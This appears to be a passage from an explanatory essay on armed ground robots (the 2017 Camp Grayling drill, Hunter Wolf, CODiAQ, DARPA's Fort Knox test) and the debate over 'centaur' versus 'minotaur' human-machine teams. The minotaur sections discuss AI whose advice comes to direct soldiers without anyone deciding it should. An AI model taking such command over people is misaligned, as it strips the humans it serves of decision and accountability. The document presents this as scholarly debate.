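| M113 armoured carrier, 2017 | .50-calibre machine gun | A driver in a following vehicle | A weapons operator in the following vehicle |
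| Hunter Wolf with the 101st Airborne Division | .50-calibre machine gun | Described as autonomous | A remote operator |
| CODiAQ robot dog, 2026 | 40 mm grenade launcher or 12-gauge shotgun | The robot walks and navigates by itself | One operator with a hand controller |
| DARPA's four vehicles, October 2026 | Simulated engagements | The vehicles moved and searched as a team | A human had to approve any engagement |

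The 2017 exercise at Camp Grayling in Michigan was the US Army's first live-fire drill with soldiers and armed ground robots together, according to The Blaze's *US Army holds drill that pairs live soldiers with ground robots*. The army wanted to learn how they could fight at close quarters, where it isn't always clear where a gun can safely fire. The article also repeats a story that the army effectively grounded SWORDS, a small armed robot that American troops took to Iraq, after it swung its gun unpredictably. The story is second-hand, so it is weak evidence about what happened, but it is easy to understand why anyone who has to stand near such a robot would fear this.

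The Hunter Wolf is a wheeled carrier that hauls ammunition, water and batteries. The version in the 101st Airborne's exercise also had a gun linked to a radar. Ageev's *Hunter Wolf* gives the gun's calibre as 50 mm, evidently a mistake for .50 inch, and says the robot can scan the ground ahead while soldiers stay back. The robot could bring a squad its supplies and cover its position, but a squad that sends it towards the enemy may lose both the supplies and the cover.

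Skyborne Technologies' armed robot, CODiAQ, can climb stairs and cross rubble. 24 Kanal reports that the Pentagon ordered 14 robots and 28 weapon modules for $6.5 million, and planned live-fire training for October 2026. An army test centre had already checked the system's safety. The robot controls its own footing so that the operator can concentrate on the mission. This might help a squad entering a building, but the operator still has to track the soldiers who share rooms and corridors with the robot.

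DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, went further in automating movement. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes how the agency's four vehicles crossed hilly ground together at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in search of simulated enemies. A human had to approve each engagement, so the test was close to semi-autonomous in its use of force. Because the enemies were simulated, the result is better evidence that the vehicles can search together than that soldiers could safely fight among them.

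### Will machines give the orders?

Armies usually promise soldiers that robots will do the dull and dangerous work while humans stay in charge. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre calls this kind of team a *centaur*, after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, think the opposite arrangement is more likely in much of land warfare, with artificial intelligence choosing the goals and human soldiers carrying them out. They call this kind of team a *minotaur*, after the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body.

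Their argument has four steps:

1. AI is improving faster at planning and choosing targets than robots are at moving through mud, forests and buildings.
2. Armies can therefore replace human judgment sooner than human hands and legs.
3. As the AI becomes more reliable, a soldier who ignores its advice puts others at risk, so the advice gradually acquires the force of an order.
4. Teams that accept the machine's direction will defeat teams that don't, which pushes every army towards minotaurs.

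Workers in Amazon's warehouses already follow instructions from software on what to collect and where to find it, because machines can track millions of goods but are bad at picking them up. An infantry squad might come to work in a similar way through headsets that mark threats and suggest movements. At the road junction, the display might label the three figures as hostile and show a rifleman which one to cover. The computer could then end up directing the squad without anyone having decided that it should.

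Sparrow and Henschke also see a moral case for minotaurs. Faster and better-informed decisions might prevent friendly fire, and they cite Strawser's argument that armies shouldn't expose soldiers to unnecessary risk. But it troubles them that a machine could send people to die. It can't respect them as persons or give them its reasons, so its power over them may be arbitrary. They concede that it is hard to answer the reply that soldiers already accept orders from officers who don't always explain themselves. Even so, they suspect that putting humans under the command of machines implies that the machines matter more.

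They also ask whom parents should blame if a machine sends their child to his death. They expect the law, if not morality, to hold a human higher in the chain of command responsible. That would leave Sparrow's older objection unanswered.

The evidence from Ukraine supports the first step better than the rest. Rough ground stops robots, and soldiers have to follow them to change batteries and hold trenches. Humans also still plan the raids, steer the machines and fire the guns. Zinkevych's team was a "centaur", a combination of humans and machines in which the humans made the decisions from a safer position than the robots. The growing number of supply missions shows that machines can do some physical work on the ground before they are good at physical work in general.

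Scharre replied in a US Army War College podcast, *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (Scharre and Sparrow, 2023). He accepted that physical work is hard for machines and called the minotaur a useful warning, but stressed that people can choose how to use the technology. Some tasks might belong to humans even if machines do them better. Both men recognised that an army can't easily reserve tasks for humans if it expects to lose a war by doing so.

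Other replies keep the human in charge but move the human-machine team to headquarters. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* agrees that robots lag behind software and can't match infantry on difficult ground, and proposes human-led teams for planning at every level of war. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* supports a similar idea with chess, where a human and a computer together once played better than either alone. Scharre said in the podcast that this is no longer true, because the human now only gets in the way. The chess example therefore no longer supports the case for centaurs, though humans may remain useful for longer in war, which is far less orderly than chess.

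Sparrow and Henschke admit that their contrast is too sharp. A squad could take directions from software while a human officer commands the software. The squad would then be a minotaur at one level and part of a centaur at another. This arrangement may reassure generals more than the soldiers in the squad. In their later podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow imagines a soldier at a checkpoint who can explain his presence only by saying that a computer sent him there. Local people would have good reason to distrust an army that gave this answer.

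Henschke proposes training soldiers to question a machine's commands, as armies already train them to recognise unlawful orders. This should work best when a plan arrives an hour before an attack. A rifleman whose headset has just marked a man as hostile has much less time to object, and he may not know what the machine detected.
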